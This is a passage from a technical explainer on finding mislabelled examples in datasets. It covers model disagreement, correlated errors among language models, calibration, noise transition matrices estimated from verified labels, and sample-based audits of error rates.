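The second model mainly reduces false alarms. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels are correct, and each model misclassifies 10% of the correctly labelled examples and disagrees with 80 of the 100 wrong labels. One model alone flags 90 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, a precision of 47%. If a label is flagged only when both models disagree with it, and their mistakes are independent, the pair flags 9 correct labels and 64 wrong ones. Precision rises to 88%, but recall falls from 80% to 64%, because a wrong label is missed if either model repeats the labeller's mistake.

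A stricter version also uses the models' confidence. Hao and colleagues first calibrate each model on part of the data. For image models they use temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single fitted number. They then sort the examples by confidence into 15 bins of equal size. They flag a label only if both models disagree with it and both predictions fall into their model's K most accurate bins. Increasing K produces more flags but lowers precision.

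They tested the method on half of ImageNet's validation images, using two models near the top of a public accuracy ranking, and compared it with confident learning's off-diagonal counts. Annotators checked a random sample of 1,000 flagged images. The results table is ambiguous because it gives the number of labels that both methods flagged as 1,203 in one row and 1,283 in the other. The most plausible reading of the remaining figures follows.

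| Labels flagged only by | Number | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-model rule | 994 | 66.5% |
| Confident learning | 82 | 53.7% |

The two-model rule also had higher precision than confident learning when both flagged the same number of images. The two methods differ in how they turn predictions into flags. As Hao and colleagues describe it, confident learning also used a model that hadn't trained on the validation labels, so this comparison doesn't show the benefit of independent predictions.

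The precision figures may also be too high. Annotators saw both models' predictions beside the given label, and were told to call the label wrong if they could confirm a model's suggestion but couldn't judge the label itself. The error categories also include images with several objects, where the given label may be correct. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the unflagged images. Hao and colleagues use "detection rate" to mean the share of the dataset that a method flags.

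Together, the two best-ranked models reached 90.1% accuracy on the original labels and 96.3% after cleaning. Hao and colleagues conclude that ImageNet is nearly saturated. However, the cleaning targets images whose labels differ from the predictions of two strong models. This would raise the scores of other strong models even where the label was right.

### Models that share mistakes

The ImageNet results suggest that the two models' errors weren't independent. About a third of the 994 labels were right, so both models rejected at least 330 correct labels. Models near the top of the ranking disagree with roughly 10% of ImageNet's labels. Even if all those disagreements were model errors, two models with independent errors would both be wrong on only about 1% of the 25,000 labels, or 250.

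Separate training data doesn't help much if its labels came from the same source as the labels being checked. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* trained models on one part of a collection of scanned documents and used them to check another. With Cleanlab's default settings, confident learning still found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

Language models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, possibly because they learnt from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

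These rates affect how many wrong labels a checking model can find. The share that simple disagreement misses is

P(checking model wrong | label wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

Suppose the checking model is wrong on half of the questions that the labeller got wrong. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker misses 30% of the wrong labels, compared with 17% if the models chose their wrong answers at random. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same, so the checker misses half of the wrong labels.

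Choosing a checking model from another developer may not help much. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points, and sharing an architecture added about eight. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the overlap in training data, so how much it contributes is uncertain.

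The same study also used the strongest model from each company or architecture to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked as correct wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A strong checking model is therefore likely to underestimate the error rate of a weaker labeller.

Hao and colleagues' tests on language benchmarks have the same problem. They used Qwen-32B and LLaMA-70B to look for wrong answers in MMLU, ARC and MBPP, which cover general knowledge, science and short programming tasks. Precision fell as the two models became less confident. But GPT-4o rather than a person decided which reference answers were wrong, so a mistake that all three models shared would have counted as an error in the benchmark.

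Agreement among many models can still be strong evidence against a label. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that none of 37 models gave the reference answer to 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same alternative. In six of the seven, the reference answer was wrong or several options were correct. For most of the 160 questions, however, the reference answer was the only correct option. Agreement on one alternative was therefore much stronger evidence of a bad label than every model rejecting the reference answer.

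Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, combined predictions from four language models and four prompts to decide whether a text was factually consistent with a source. They did not train any model on the labels. Two of the researchers reviewed every label that differed from the combined prediction, without seeing the label or the prediction. Each row of the table covers 160 examples, and the precision can be calculated from the other two columns.

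| Dataset | Disagreement | Labels found wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC, fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models' combined confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Confidence was therefore useful for choosing which labels to review first. But the researchers assumed that all undisputed labels were right, so the error rates are lower bounds and the study can't measure recall.

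*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024) combines predictions from networks that all learnt from the suspect labels. Each network was run several times with random units switched off, and the predictions were averaged. On CIFAR-10 with 5% planted errors, using the averaged predictions and counting only examples on which the network was fairly certain overall raised precision from 34% to 56%, compared with ordinary pruning by noise rate, but lowered recall from 92% to 86%. The planted errors depended only on the class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method finds systematic mistakes. There is little reason to expect that it would, since every prediction came from a network trained on the wrong labels.

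### What calibration can and can't correct

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of calibration on 19 text and tabular datasets. The labels came from simple rules, as in Sedova and Roth's experiments. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong, and the errors depended on the input.

The researchers trained linear classifiers on these labels and used four detection scores to rank the examples. One score, which they call CleanLab, is an example's average self-confidence across models that hadn't trained on it. They removed the most suspect examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on correctly labelled test data. They then repeated the procedure after calibrating the checking models on correctly labelled held-out examples.

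For the CleanLab score, calibration with isotonic regression lowered the test loss on 12 datasets, raised it on four and left it unchanged on three. On Amazon reviews the loss fell from 0.59 to 0.35, close to the 0.33 from training only on correctly labelled examples, but the median reduction across the 19 datasets was only about 0.02.

Calibration helped partly because the original detectors removed too many examples from rare classes. After calibration, they removed examples from rare and common classes at similar rates. Subtracting each class's average self-confidence, an option in Cleanlab, should help with the same problem. In this experiment, the subtraction lowered the loss on six datasets and raised it on five.

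A lower test loss doesn't necessarily mean the method found more errors. On the bioresponse dataset, the calibrated CleanLab score led to a loss of 0.67, lower than the 0.72 from a perfect filter. Chibane and colleagues don't report recall.

Chibane and colleagues also calibrated the models on labels with the same kind of errors as the training data. This worsened the results about as often as it improved them. The experiment shows only that calibrating on noisy labels did no significant harm, although they conclude that calibration seems to help regardless of label noise. When the calibration labels were correct, a few dozen examples were enough to improve the results somewhat.

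As with the Shibas, calibration to wrong labels can't identify the sarcastic reviews as errors, because the sarcasm-aware model's probability of 1 for positive already matches their given labels. Calibration to correct labels doesn't identify them either. Isotonic regression replaces each score with an observed frequency, but never gives a higher score a lower probability. The 500 reviews with a score of 0.95 are all truly positive and the 100 with a score of 1 are all truly negative, so isotonic regression gives both groups the same probability, 500/600 = 0.83. The class thresholds become about 0.80 for positive and 0.95 for negative, and the confident joint finds the same 50 scattered errors as before. The correct labels show that one in six of these positive predictions is wrong, but not which ones.

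### Estimating the transition matrix from verified labels

A small set of verified labels can instead be used to estimate how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, introduced a method for this called Gold Loss Correction. They train a model on the unverified labels, then apply it to the verified examples. For each true class j, the estimate is

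p(given = i | true = j) ≈ average of p(i; x) over the verified examples of class j.

Elkan and Noto had used the same kind of average for their single labelling rate. Here it fills a whole noise transition matrix.

The method assumes that, once the example is known, the true label gives no further information about the given label:

p(given | true, x) = p(given | x).

Class-conditional noise means that the noisy label doesn't depend on the example x once the true label is known, whereas the new assumption is that it doesn't depend on the true label once x is known. A weak supervisor satisfies the new assumption exactly, because it sees the example but not the true label. The assumption also holds whenever each example has only one possible true label.

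Suppose people verify 50 negative reviews from the collection, 10 of them sarcastic. The sarcasm-aware model's average probability of positive on these is (40 × 0.0625 + 10 × 1)/50 = 0.25, which equals the share of negative reviews that the supervisor labelled positive. On verified positive reviews, the model's average probability of negative is 0.05. If the collection has equally many positive and negative reviews, the estimated error rate is (0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 15%, compared with 5% from the confident joint using the same model.

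Hendrycks and colleagues then train a new model, using this matrix to convert its predictions of the true class into predictions of the given label before computing the loss. For verified examples they use the ordinary loss. In one test, the unverified labels came from a weak image classifier trained for only ten passes over the data. They flattened its probabilities and sampled labels from them, so only 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 7% of the CIFAR-100 labels were correct. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of test images that the final model misclassified.

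| Dataset | Verified share | Verified labels only | All labels, no correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 |

The correction helped only slightly when 1% of the labels were verified. The uncorrected model correctly classified 72% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the wrong labels must have been scattered enough for it to learn the classes. Labels from a supervisor that always outputs its most probable class would be a harder test.

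In a separate experiment with deliberately added label errors on CIFAR-100, using the true matrix instead of the estimated one reduced the average error by only about one percentage point. Calibrating the model used to estimate the matrix made no difference.

Even with a correct matrix, the model can be wrong. Under the matrix from the reviews, a truly positive review has a 95% chance of being labeled positive, and a truly negative one has a 25% chance. All the sarcastic reviews are labeled positive, so a model that recognizes sarcasm fits them best by treating them as truly positive. Only the few verified sarcastic reviews provide evidence against this. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training directly on verified examples lets the method handle some input-dependent noise, but they attribute most of its gains to the matrix.

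### Auditing flagged and unflagged labels

If an owner wants only the error rate and the recall, reviewers can estimate them without a matrix by checking random samples of the flagged and unflagged labels separately, as the experts did for ImageNet. Suppose a method flags 100 of 1,000 labels. Reviewers check all 100 and find 50 wrong. They also check 100 of the 900 unflagged labels and find 10 wrong.

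- errors among the flagged labels: 0.50 × 100 = 50
- errors among the unflagged labels: 0.10 × 900 = 90
- error rate: (50 + 90)/1,000 = 14%
- recall: 50/140 ≈ 36%.

The two groups have to be weighted by size. The reviewers found 60 errors in 200 checks, but 30% would greatly overestimate the overall error rate because half of the checks were on flagged labels. Counting only the errors among the flagged labels would give 5%, which is much too low.

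The sample of 100 unflagged labels leaves considerable uncertainty. For 10 errors in 100, the Clopper–Pearson method, which Nahum and colleagues also used, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. The 900 unflagged labels could therefore contain between about 44 and 159 errors. The error rate for the whole dataset could be from 9% to 21%, and the recall from 24% to 53%. Correcting for having checked a ninth of the unflagged labels would narrow the interval slightly. Checking four times as many would at least halve its width.

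In a large dataset, even a small error rate can mean many errors. If reviewers found no errors in 100 unflagged labels, the confidence interval for the error rate would still extend to 3.6%. At that rate, a million unflagged labels would contain 36,000 errors.

The audit gives an average error rate, so it can't distinguish 900 labels that each have a 10% chance of being wrong from 90 sarcastic reviews whose labels are all wrong and 810 other reviews whose labels are all right. Knowing the correct number of errors can even make automatic removal worse. In the collection of 1,000 reviews, 150 labels are wrong, and the sarcasm-aware model's self-confidence is lowest for the 50 scattered errors. If the owner removes the 150 labels with the lowest self-confidence, they lose those 50 errors and 100 correct labels of plain negative reviews. The sarcastic reviews would be removed last because their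 labels have a self-confidence of 1.

Reading the errors found in the audit can reveal patterns that a count would miss. If nearly all the wrong labels in the sample belong to sarcastic reviews, the owner can search for other sarcastic reviews and audit them as a separate group. A reviewer has to recognize what the errors have in common, and the owner needs a way to find similar examples. Each group also needs a large enough sample, because ten checks would give a very imprecise estimate of its error rate.
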